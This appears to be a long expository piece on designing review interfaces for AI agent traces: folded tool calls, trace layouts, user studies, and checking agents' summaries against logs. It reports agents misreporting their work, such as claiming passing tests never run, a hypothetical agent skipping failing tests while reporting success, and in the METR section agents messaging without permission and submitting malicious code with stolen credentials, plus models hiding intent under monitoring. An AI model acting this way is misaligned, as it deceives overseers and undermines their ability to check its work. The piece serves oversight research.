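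Tool calls often contain one language inside another, such as code inside structured data. If the display can recognise the inner language, Leroy and Davis want it to apply the same method there. Their guidance on line breaks also affects the counts in omission markers. Several characters can end a line, and programs do not all recognise the same ones. Leroy and Davis want editors to show a break at every character that Unicode treats as a hard line break. In their view, editors may warn about an unexpected one but should never ignore or remove it. If the tool that counts the total and the viewer that displays the text define a line differently, the counts will not add up even when no text is missing.

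### How coding tools fold their steps

Coding agents produce long records of file reads, commands and edits, and their developers differ on how much to show. *Compact Mode Design*, a comparison by the developers of the coding agent Qwen Code, reports that Claude Code hides details by default and lets users view them temporarily. Qwen Code shows details by default, and if a user switches to the compact view, it saves that choice. A reviewer who has forgotten the setting, or who works on someone else's machine, may not realize that details are hidden, so the screen should show when the compact view is on.

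Claude Code folds calls to outside services into a line such as "Called slack 3 times". According to Anthropic, one key combination opens a detailed view of the session, and a second switches that view to show all content. Users can also click a folded result to open it, unless they have turned off mouse capture. Another key in the detailed view saves the whole conversation to a temporary file and opens it in a text editor.

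In February 2026 there was a dispute about what the folded line should contain. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026), an article on the blog of Tessl, which sells software for coding agents, reported that Anthropic had reduced the detail shown about which files the agent read, searched or changed. Users now saw lines such as "Read 3 files" without the file names.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained the new design on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that at launch the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but by early 2026 it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and its output could overwhelm users. Terminals made the problem harder because they offer one font size, support colour unevenly and sometimes draw text very slowly. Cherny said staff had used the new design for more than a month before its release and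 most users preferred it, though he accepted that it had not worked for some.

The objections came from people who used the file names to supervise the agent. One user had often noticed from the names that Claude needed more context and interrupted it before it wasted more work. Another, a chief technology officer, said that files containing the word "payment" could belong to quite different parts of a business. He wanted to see in the first few seconds that Claude was looking in the right part, then turn to another task. Several people asked what they were supposed to do with a bare count, and one suggested that Claude Code might as well show a spinner.

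Cherny replied that the team had changed the existing verbose mode to show file paths and leave most other details for the detailed view. Some users still objected because they wanted the paths in the normal view. Cherny agreed that the mode should probably have had a new name. Other users rejected the argument about slow terminals, pointing out that terminals had handled large amounts of text for decades and that Claude Code could pass the full text to an existing program for reading long files.

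Neither side had measured how many mistakes users caught with and without the file names. Cherny gave no figures for the preference he reported, and the people who complained on a forum were not a representative sample. The case for showing the names doesn't depend on what most users prefer, because the names can fit without adding rows. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, an unofficial modification of Claude Code, turns "Read 3 files" into "Read 3 files (src/foo.ts, src/bar.ts, src/baz.ts)". For more than three files, it shows the last one and the number of others. According to its documentation, Claude Code already had the names and displayed them while the agent was working, then dropped them when it collapsed the line.

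Cursor, another coding agent, had a similar fault. In a forum thread titled *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, a user reported that finished steps showed only the word "Read". A reply confirmed that the filename disappeared once the agent finished reading the file. A live display can look adequate in a demonstration but leave a poor record for someone who reviews the run later. The names in the folded line matter even more to screen reader users, who can't skim a detailed log by eye to find them.

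Cherny defended a separate change that hid reasoning text from the screen, saying that "most people don't look at it" and that leaving out the summaries made responses faster. Users can turn the summaries back on. Even if few people read the reasoning, it can matter a great deal to those checking the agent's work. In the discussion about file names, one user said he had often watched the model write that it needed to examine several things and then fail to do so, and he used those moments to step in.

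Edits need more care than file reads because they change something. Claude Code's quieter view reduces a diff, the list of lines that an edit adds and removes, to counts of those lines. Counts alone are a poor guide to importance, because one line removed and one added could be a corrected spelling mistake or a payment limit raised from 100 to 100,000. Anthropic also describes a separate panel that can show the changes beside the conversation as they accumulate.

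When a diff is too long for the screen, the interface should fold the unchanged lines first. If that isn't enough, it can fold whole files and leave each file's path and number of changed lines visible. Suppose an agent changes 1,400 lines in a generated file and six lines in the payment code. The interface can fold the 1,400 lines behind a marker and show the six in full. For a diff, the equation should count changed lines separately, because a large total of folded lines may hide that some of them are edits.

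## Laying out an agent's trace for review

Reviewers who can open any result in full still have to decide which ones to open. An agent's run may contain dozens of steps, and the trace's layout determines which steps reviewers see first and whether a claim appears near its evidence. Researchers have begun to test layouts with people who check real agent runs. These studies are small, but they resemble trace review much more closely than the research on control rooms does.

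### The usual layout and its alternatives

Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research interface for an agent that can browse the web, run code and edit files, has a typical layout. One panel is a long column of text with the user's task, the agent's plan, the actions under each step, and a final answer with a summary of the process. If the user collapses a step, a summary replaces its actions. The other panel shows the browser live during the run and keeps screenshots to view later. An icon next to an action links to the matching screenshot.

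Commercial products vary this pattern. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes Manus, which has past tasks on the left, the conversation in the middle and the agent's computer on the right, with a progress checklist and a dial for replaying the run. Operator, OpenAI's web agent, has a plainer conversation view and shows each response all at once, even if it fills several screens.

Researchers have tried several alternatives to the long column:

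| Layout | What the reviewer sees first | What opens on request |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions as boxes joined by arrows | Screenshots for a box |
| Answer with citations | The answer and a short justification | The screenshot behind an underlined phrase |
| Specification | Requirements the answer must meet and assumptions the agent made | The evidence for each one |
| Evidence pages | The web pages the answer depends on | The full list of steps |
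| Alternative paths | Several results and the choices that led to each | The reasons for one choice |

Each gives an overview first and the details on request. Their overviews contain different information, which affects which errors people can notice without opening the details.

### Small errors in a long trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues began by watching 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI for the first time. Each participant ran three tasks at once, since people who delegate work to an agent usually do something else while it runs. The researchers then checked whether the person and the agent together reached the right result, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

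Adding a pizza to an online shopping cart went wrong in one of nine attempts. In that attempt, the log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the browser showed two. Collecting all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site went wrong in five of ten attempts, mostly because the agent never scrolled down to the appetizer section.

The hardest task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state. Magentic-UI had prompted one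 of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

These results depend both on whether participants noticed a problem and on whether they could get the agent to fix it. They also show how a run can go wrong without any step looking alarming. For example, an estimated price looks like any other line in the trace, and the arithmetic that follows may be correct.

Participants called the text and screenshots verbose and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or checked the trace only if the answer seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website and said this defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway.

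### Three shorter layouts

The researchers next compared the flowchart, the cited answer and the specification by testing them on another group of 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. Participants imagined that they were returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct, or said that there was too little information to tell. The full Magentic-UI trace was available beside each design.

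| Design | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. The specification scored highest, but each design had its own three tasks, so easier questions could explain some of the difference. The grading was also uneven, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs.

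The specification also took the longest, and its users went back to the full trace eight times, versus four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some users said it took the facts out of context. The extra time and the returns to the trace may themselves have helped people find errors.

On average, participants ranked the full Magentic-UI trace last for overall preference, but the eight whom the researchers also asked about checking ranked it first for that purpose because of its detail. A builder who asks users only which layout they like could therefore remove the one they would want for a difficult case.

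### The same errors, found faster

For a controlled comparison, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace. Their new interface listed requirements and assumptions below the answer. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an entry scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted both.

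Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the usual layout. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of interfaces and tasks, and participants had about five minutes per task. The researchers report Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

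| Measure | Usual layout | New layout | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when an error was found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when an error was missed, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for time includes zero, so the apparent 41-second saving could be due to chance. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero.

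The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that participants found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either layout, but rejected two correct answers with the usual layout and none with the new one. The new layout therefore seems to have made people quicker at finding the errors they would have found anyway, and more confident about the 11 they missed.

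The ticks are one possible cause of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand from the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. This is realistic because an automatic version would also make mistakes. One participant complained that a tick looked like complete certainty.

The study may also underestimate the effect of layout. Participants could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which would reduce any difference between the two interfaces. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday use.

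### Why a sensible process reassures people

In the comparison of three designs, participants who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. They wrote that the steps seemed logical, or that they would have done much the same. That is a fair way to judge a plan, but it can easily miss mistakes in how the agent carried it out. For example, "Open the aquarium's website, find the ticket prices, multiply by four and compare with the annual pass" is a good plan whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it. A flowchart shows those steps clearly but doesn't show that the price was a guess.

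Comparing the agent's process with how they would have done the task themselves helped some participants. One found an error because the flowchart had no step for checking whether the people who recommended a hike had children. People seem able to notice a missing step, but a step done badly looks the same as one done well. The presence of evidence could also be reassuring in itself, as some participants cited the screenshots as a reason for trust without looking at every one.

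Experiments with text explanations support the same conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in flawed chains of reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) covers a case in which participants had important information that they knew the AI lacked. They still agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning, even in brief form. The rate was 77.3 percent without the reasoning, 81.3 percent with a brief version and 81.7 percent with an extensive one.

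*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a measure that suits review well:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust was 41.9 percent among people who saw a reasoning trace. That number depends partly on how many of the answers were wrong, so comparing displays is more useful. False trust was lowest when people saw points both for and against the answer. A trace normally contains only points in its favor, because the agent records the steps that led to its conclusion.

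Putting evidence next to claims may make people warier without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to its source. Participants trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but how much they relied on its answers did not change significantly. Readers still have to check the claims themselves, though this layout makes that easier.

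### Assumptions and failed searches

Assumptions the agent made where the user's request left something open, and things it looked for but did not find, are easy to lose in a list of actions because neither is an action.

Magentic-UI's assumptions about residency show how arbitrary such choices can be. On the Seattle Children's Museum website, which lists all prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. It consistently assumed the opposite on the Seattle Aquarium website, where visitors must tick a box to claim residency. Nothing in the user's request explains the difference, and a reviewer who reads about either run will find that every step matches the page. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed a similar pattern in the benchmark answers they used, which defaulted to whatever was easiest on the website.

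*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an answer that is valid for the task as written from one that is valid for the user. In one example, a teacher asks an agent for the cost of aquarium tickets, checks the price against the website and buys the tickets. On arrival she has to pay a surcharge, because the agent assumed that all the pupils lived in the state. Checking the trace more carefully would have helped her only if she had realized that residency mattered.

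To test whether people think of such alternatives themselves, they gave 48 novice analysts two questions about data. For one question, participants saw a single AI-generated analysis, and for the other they saw three or nine. All the analyses were defensible, but they gave very different results, and the researchers deliberately chose the lowest or highest result for the single display. They measured how far people moved towards the result they saw:

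weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 10, sees 50 and ends at 40 has a weight of advice of 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Participants relied less on the extreme results when they saw several analyses, and their final estimates were closer to the middle of the range. After seeing only one analysis, they rarely suggested a specific alternative. Viewing several analyses took more mental effort, and showing nine instead of three added little benefit. A list of assumptions raises the same alternatives with less work, since the agent doesn't have to carry them all out, but it doesn't show how much each choice would change the answer.

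The display should make failed searches just as clear. One participant in the comparison of three designs preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two designs conveyed unjustified confidence. The display should also separate "not found" from "contradicted". If the agent finds no youth price, the reviewer may be able to find one elsewhere, but if the aquarium's website gives a different price from the one in the answer, the answer is wrong.

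Both lists can be incomplete. In the controlled study, two participants became suspicious when the interface listed few or no assumptions. Others wanted a search engine to confirm that missing information was really missing. An empty list should therefore have a label such as "No assumptions detected by the checking model", which is a weaker claim than "No assumptions".

### Finding a step quickly

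Two further interfaces do well at the narrower task of helping people find things in a trace. *AgentGUI* shows the same run in four views: a feed of events, a timeline of how long each part took, a terminal view of the commands and a detailed technical log. Eight participants answered questions about two long runs, using AgentGUI for one and an existing dashboard for the other. An agent trained an image classifier in one run and improved a prompt for answering medical questions in the other.

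Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, 38 percent less than the 145 seconds they took with the dashboard. Accuracy was 93 percent with AgentGUI and 80 percent with the dashboard, though a low score of 50 percent with the dashboard contributed to that gap. The largest time saving, 74 seconds, was on questions about the files the agent had produced. The experimenters told participants where to look for the relevant information, but a reviewer with an unfamiliar trace would have to work that out herself.

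*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a set of cards, one for each subtask. Each card contains a graph of actions, where larger nodes mark actions that took longer and red nodes mark actions that failed. Clicking a node opens the matching record in the conversation. The design followed interviews with 12 experienced users, who doubted summaries written by the agent and wanted to see what it had done.

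Twenty participants each answered ten multiple-choice questions about real coding sessions, five with the graph and five with the ordinary text log. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error was and what had caused it. Participants were 95 percent accurate with the graph, taking 44.0 seconds on average, and 76 percent accurate with the log, taking 99.7 seconds.

These are large improvements, but both studies supplied the questions. Finding the cause of a known error is easier than deciding whether there is an error at all. A VibeTrace user whose run had failed to produce a webpage saw three red nodes. One marked a temporary limit on web searches, which did no harm. The other two led him to the cause, which was that the agent had no permission to write files. In the aquarium task, there may be no red nodes, because software can carry out an estimate without any failure.

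Layouts for reasoning text have had less success so far. *ReTrace* (2025) compares raw reasoning text with two visual layouts, a timeline and a diagram of nested blocks. Participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text, 16 with the timeline and 17 with the diagram. The questions were easy to verify, so there was little room for either layout to improve accuracy.

### What to leave off the first screen

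Designers have a good case for hiding much of a log. In *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, Yocco warns against a "data dump" of every event, which users learn to ignore until something breaks. He describes an insurer whose agent logged more than 50 events per claim. The design team hid technical, low-stakes events, such as checking a backup server, and showed those that could affect the payout, such as comparing the repair estimate with the car's book value.

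Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, labelled every step in 96 web agent runs and found that reviewers needed only about three of the 12 steps in an average run to trace or verify the answer. Their interface, also called HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the web pages that matter and reopens them with the agent's filters and search terms in place, which an ordinary link would lose. In a study with 14 participants, people who reached the right answer took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with a list of links. Participants ended with the right answer in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and 42 of 56 with the links.

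The software or the designer may hide the wrong event. HANSEL's model found 86.3 percent of the 211 pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, missing about 29. The researchers also excluded failed attempts and blocked pages from their definition of evidence, and they told the model to discard abandoned plans. This shortens the display, but in the aquarium task a reviewer most needs to see the failed search for a youth price. HANSEL does make one kind of gap visible, because an answer that the agent gave from memory has no page to show.

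Yocco's users were insurance customers who were anxious while they waited, and more specific status messages restored their confidence. That is a reasonable aim for customers, but reviewers need to be accurate, and the controlled study of Magentic-UI suggests that a reviewer's confidence can rise while her accuracy stays the same.

Sorting events by type is also hard. Yocco's own table of examples classes archiving an email as irreversible, though most people can restore one, and sending a draft to a client as reversible, though the sender can't undo it once the client has read it. The importance of an event often depends on the run. Leaving a box unticked is trivial on most websites, but on the aquarium's ticket page it changes the price.

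A safer rule is to fold routine types of events by default, but show any event on the first screen if it failed, if the agent gave up on it, or if it supplied a value used in the answer. The rest can stay behind a marker that shows how many of each kind were hidden, such as "14 page loads, 6 scrolls". This brings back some clutter, including harmless failures like the search limit in VibeTrace, but a reviewer can dismiss those in seconds.

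### A first screen for the aquarium task

The aquarium task can show how these parts fit together. The calculation is simple:

saving = 4 × one day's tickets − annual passes

If the agent's estimate of the five-year-old's ticket is $5 too low, the saving it reports is $20 too low. If residents pay $3 less per ticket and the two-year-old enters free, treating a resident family as visitors overstates the saving by 4 × 3 × $3, or $36. Either mistake could reverse the decision to buy the passes.

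The left half of the screen could contain the following, from top to bottom. The wording and the counts are illustrative.

| Part | Text on the first screen | What opens on request |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The user's request in full | Later changes to the request |
| Answer | The saving and the calculation, with each price labelled "found" or "estimated" | The page that gives the price |
| Not found | "Youth ticket price. The agent used an estimate." | The searches it tried |
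| Assumptions | "The family does not live in Washington." "All four visits cost the same as the date checked." "The two-year-old enters free." | The alternative and its effect on the saving |
| Requirements | "Two adults and two children: included." "Four visits: included." "A published price for each person: not met." | The step that supports each entry |
| Steps | "4 stages, 26 actions: 3 failed actions listed, 23 folded" | Every action in order |

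The right half shows the aquarium's ticket page as the agent saw it, with the date and the residency box highlighted. When the reviewer clicks an entry on the left, the matching page or step opens on the right, so she doesn't have to remember a price while looking for its source.

The missing price and the assumptions come before the requirements because people may stop reading once they see a row of successes. For the same reason, the requirements are marked in plain words instead of green ticks. The steps are at the bottom but still on the first screen, since people in the studies struggled when a display kept them from seeing the process. Nobody has tested this arrangement, and it depends on software that can recognise an estimate or an assumption in the trace.

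A reviewer who lives in Seattle would see from the third part of the screen that a price is missing and from the fourth that the agent has put her family in the wrong group. She could then tick the residency box on the ticket page, look up the youth price and correct the calculation without opening any of the 23 folded actions.

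## Summaries of reasoning and actions, and what they leave out

When software cuts lines from a log, it can put an omission marker where they were. A summary has no such place for a step it leaves out, because the model writes new sentences, each of which may draw on steps from anywhere in the run. For example, "I fixed the rounding error and all tests pass" looks equally complete whether the agent took four steps or four hundred.

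A summary can also describe things that never happened. A shortened log may mislead, but it contains only lines the program printed. A reviewer therefore has to check a summary for invented facts as well as missing ones. She can check for inventions by looking for the evidence behind each sentence, but to find omissions she has to read the source, which she was using the summary to avoid.

### Agents' reports on their own work

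Coding agents usually finish with a message about what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares these messages with logs of the work. It uses SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The collection contains 355,942 tool calls, and 82.9 percent of the sessions come from Claude Code.

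A session can leave a plan, a log of tool calls and a final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the surrounding software records the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to split the reports into separate claims. Fixed rules matched a claim to the log if it named a file or command, and the model judged the claims that the rules could not place, which were about half of the total. The researchers then calculated how much of each log the report left out:

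omission = 1 − (logged actions matched to a claim ÷ all logged actions)

Average omission across 5,115 sessions was 90.6 percent, so a report referred to about one action in eleven.

The 90.6 percent figure is high largely because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Under that rule, four claims can cover at most 6.8 percent of 59 actions. "I checked the configuration files" counts as covering one action even if the agent opened 20 files. Many of the unmentioned actions are presumably searches and file reads that no reviewer would need to see. The figure therefore measures how condensed the reports are, not how often they hide something important.

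The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action it implied. The list's average F1 against the log was 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1 where wrong or missing entries lower the score. Length limits this score too, since a list of four correct entries scores 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13, against a log of 59 actions. A developer might do better, because the researchers told the model not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken.

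The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a reviewer can't pick out the runs that went wrong by looking for reports that mention few actions.

The individual cases are more worrying than the averages. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push command. Almost a third of all claims described outcomes like these rather than actions. Reviewers most need to check outcomes, but a log of actions often can't confirm them directly.

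The study can't show how common false claims are. The model judged 35.3 percent of claims unsupported, but its verdicts were unreliable. In a check of 99 claims, it was more lenient than a human coder, accepting 66 where the coder accepted 36, and the two agreed on only 55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich publish the 35.3 percent figure but draw no conclusion from it. The same leniency would tend to make the omission rate look lower than it is.

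They also tested whether reports drift towards the plan when the agent does something else. Agents abandoned an average of 27.7 percent of their planned steps. To measure drift, the researchers reduced the plan, log and report to sequences of action types and calculated a repair index:

repair index = share of the report found in the plan − share of the report found in the log

The index is the share of the agent's report that matches its plan minus the share that matches the log, counting only steps that appear in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but skips the test and reports all three. The whole report matches the plan and two-thirds of it matches the log, so the index is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. The index was positive in 38.7 percent of 2,327 sessions, with a median of zero, and tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans (correlation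 0.55).

Part of that rise follows from the definitions. The index can be positive only if the agent departs from the plan, because when the log contains every planned step in the planned order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, but that does not remove this link, so the correlation is weaker evidence of drift than it appears.

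Their advice to show the plan and the log beside the report doesn't depend on that correlation, because a planned test with no matching test run is worth checking either way. But departing from the plan isn't necessarily a fault, and in this study it didn't predict whether a developer later corrected the code.

### Omissions in medical summaries

Doctors have compared model-written summaries with patient records, which gives some idea of how such summaries fail outside programming. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, a review of 30 studies found hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the source, at rates from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. Only two of the studies tested their models on data from other institutions or patient groups, and only one analysed the risk to patients. The range is too wide for any single figure to apply to agent traces,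 and a hallucination rate doesn't measure how much a summary leaves out.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examines errors in summaries that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 wrote of 100 emergency visits. The models could write accurate summaries but were prone to inventing details and omitting clinically relevant ones. Individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. Different types of error seemed to appear in different parts of the summary, which could help a reviewer decide where to look.

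People leave things out as well. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, notes written by a model scored an average of 4.00 out of 5 for completeness, and notes written by physicians scored 4.16. The model's notes scored 3 or lower in 43 of 150 ratings, and the physicians' notes did so in 34 of 150. Of the six qualities compared, completeness had the smallest gap and readability had the largest, at 0.64 points. Both studies used models that are now old.

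To get an omission rate, which ratings like these don't provide, someone has to list the facts in the source and check each one against the summary. The result depends heavily on which facts are listed. Suppose a record has 200 sentences, 12 of which affect treatment, and the summary misses three of those 12 and nothing else. The omission rate is 1.5 percent of all sentences but 25 percent of those that affect treatment. A builder comparing summarising tools by their published rates needs to know which rate each vendor calculated.

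### What developers show of a model's reasoning

A reviewer who doubts a summary of actions can usually check it against the log, but may have no access to the raw reasoning behind a summary of reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the time of GPT-5.5, the company does not expose the raw reasoning of the models it hosts and provides a summary only if the developer requests one. Google does the same for its Gemini models, as does Anthropic for its newer models, though some older Anthropic models return the summary by default.

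The companies differ more in the reasons they give. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives its reason only as "for safety". OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published when it released its first reasoning model, o1. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, for example, and thought this would work only if it did not train the model to keep its reasoning acceptable. But it did not want users to see reasoning that had not been trained in this way. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

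Anthropic's main concern is distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output. The company's *Preserved thinking* warns that a model distilled without permission could gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse. Anthropic encrypts the full reasoning partly for this reason, and encryption also protects private information in it if someone shares or leaks a transcript. Google recommends its summaries for insight and debugging but gives no reason for withholding the raw text.

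Most of these reasons concern competitors or end users, but a reviewer using the ordinary service faces the same restrictions. Models that an organisation runs itself can be an exception. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks hosts of gpt-oss, its family of open models, to return the raw reasoning unless a request excludes it.

Sometimes reviewers may not get even a summary. Google's *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese guide for developers, warns that some reasoning, such as images, may have no text summary. Faults can also cause summaries to go missing. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a responder reproduced empty summaries on three models. In another thread, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user complained that OpenAI's coding agent had stopped showing summaries in July 2026, although the API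 still supplied them. A blank panel could mean that the model did no reasoning, that nobody requested a summary, or that something broke. The review interface should label the panel with the cause, or with "cause unknown".

The interface can at least show how much text the summary condenses. OpenAI and Google both report how many tokens (word fragments) a model used for reasoning. In one of OpenAI's examples, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the label could read "Summary of 1,024 reasoning tokens, raw text unavailable."

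Showing reviewers the raw text would not settle every doubt, because the reasoning itself may not be truthful. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and taught the models to hide their intent.

### Making a summary checkable

Suppose an agent has to fix a rounding error in a billing program. It takes 40 logged steps and reports: "I traced the rounding error to the invoice code. I corrected the calculation. All tests pass. I have committed the change." This summary describes a sensible process but leaves out how well the agent carried it out, as did the summaries of grouped steps that hid errors in web agents' runs.

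A builder can start by linking each sentence in a summary to the log lines it summarizes. For example, a sentence about changing a calculation would link to the edits, and a sentence about committing would link to the commit command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each outcome to the action that verified it, and marking the outcome if no such action exists. "All tests pass" should link to a test run. If the agent only searched the test files, the sentence should get a warning instead.

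Such links are more reliable if the software records them while the agent writes its report. When the study's model matched claims afterwards, it accepted 37 that the human coder rejected. Exact matches on file names and commands are safer than a model's judgement, but they cover only claims that include a file name or command.

Once the links exist, software can work backwards from the log and list every step that no sentence covers. It can also calculate the share of steps covered, counting a step once even if several sentences link to it:

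coverage = steps linked to at least one sentence ÷ all steps

| Type of step | In the log | Linked to a sentence | Not linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and searches | 26 | 2 | 24 |
| Edits | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Test runs | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Installations | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deletions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Commits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **11** | **29** |

Coverage is 11 of 40 steps, or 27.5 percent, but the last column is more useful than that figure. The interface can collapse the 24 uncovered reads and searches and list the other five uncovered steps in full. The reviewer opens the edit and finds that the agent told the test program to skip two failing tests. The link behind "All tests pass" would have reassured her, because the final test run did finish without failures. She finds the edit that made that sentence misleading only because it is in the list of uncovered steps.

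Coverage is a bad target. If the agent adds "I also reviewed the surrounding code" and links it to the remaining 24 reads and searches, coverage rises to 35 ÷ 40, or 87.5 percent, but the same five steps are still missing. A sentence can also link to a step without conveying what the step did. For example, "I corrected the calculation" covers seven edits, one of which could have changed a tax rate.

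A fixed list of questions helps with this. A second model reads the log without seeing the agent's report and answers the same questions for every run, giving step numbers each time:

- What did the agent delete or overwrite?
- Which tests failed, and what did the agent do about each one?
- What did it install, send or publish?
- Which values or rules did it change?
- Which parts of the request did it not carry out?

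A fixed list of questions makes omissions easier to see, because an unanswered question leaves a blank. The reviewer can also test a specific answer such as "none found in 40 steps". Software can often answer the question about deletions from the log alone, without a model. But the list covers only problems that its builder foresaw, and the second model may misread a step just as the first one did. The case for coverage lists and fixed questions rests on reasoning like this, not on trials with reviewers.

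### Random samples and very large records

A reviewer can also test a summary by reading random parts of the source, which becomes more important as the source grows. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It describes how three researchers worked for six days through more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents had exchanged without permission, along with about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI supplied the transcripts with their raw reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long.

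About 63,000 of the items were individual messages. Reading each for ten seconds would have taken 175 hours. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, so they would have had almost no time left for the transcripts.

The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed subagents. The agents looked for patterns and selected a few passages for people to inspect. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The researchers spot-checked it where they could, but many messages made little sense without a lot of surrounding context, and they had to take much of the analysis on trust.

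The researchers describe several known errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the original account might have overstated the problem. A second opinion from the same model is therefore weak confirmation. The researchers also found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

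To find out whether their transcripts were complete, they drew a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant message activity. A reviewer can check a summary similarly, by drawing random steps from the log and seeing whether the summary accounts for them. Customers who receive only summarised reasoning can do this with tool calls but not with the raw reasoning.

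The size of the sample determines what it can find. If a share p of the steps contradicts the summary, the chance that n random steps include at least one of them is roughly:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one step in 20 contradicts the summary, a random sample of 30 steps has a 79 percent chance of including at least one that does. If the only problem is a single step among 1,000, the chance is 3 percent. Random samples can therefore show whether a summarising model makes frequent mistakes, but they will probably miss a single disastrous action. A reviewer who fears such an action should read every deletion, payment and outgoing message, and sample randomly from the remaining steps.

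## Showing more alerts than fit on the screen

Monitors can check every action an agent takes, including a single disastrous one that a random sample would probably miss. But people have to read the alerts, and even an accurate monitor can raise more than they can open. Harmful actions are rare, so even a low error rate on the many harmless ones can produce a large number of false alarms.

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. The monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones:

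harmful actions flagged = 0.90 × 10 = 9

harmless actions flagged = 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

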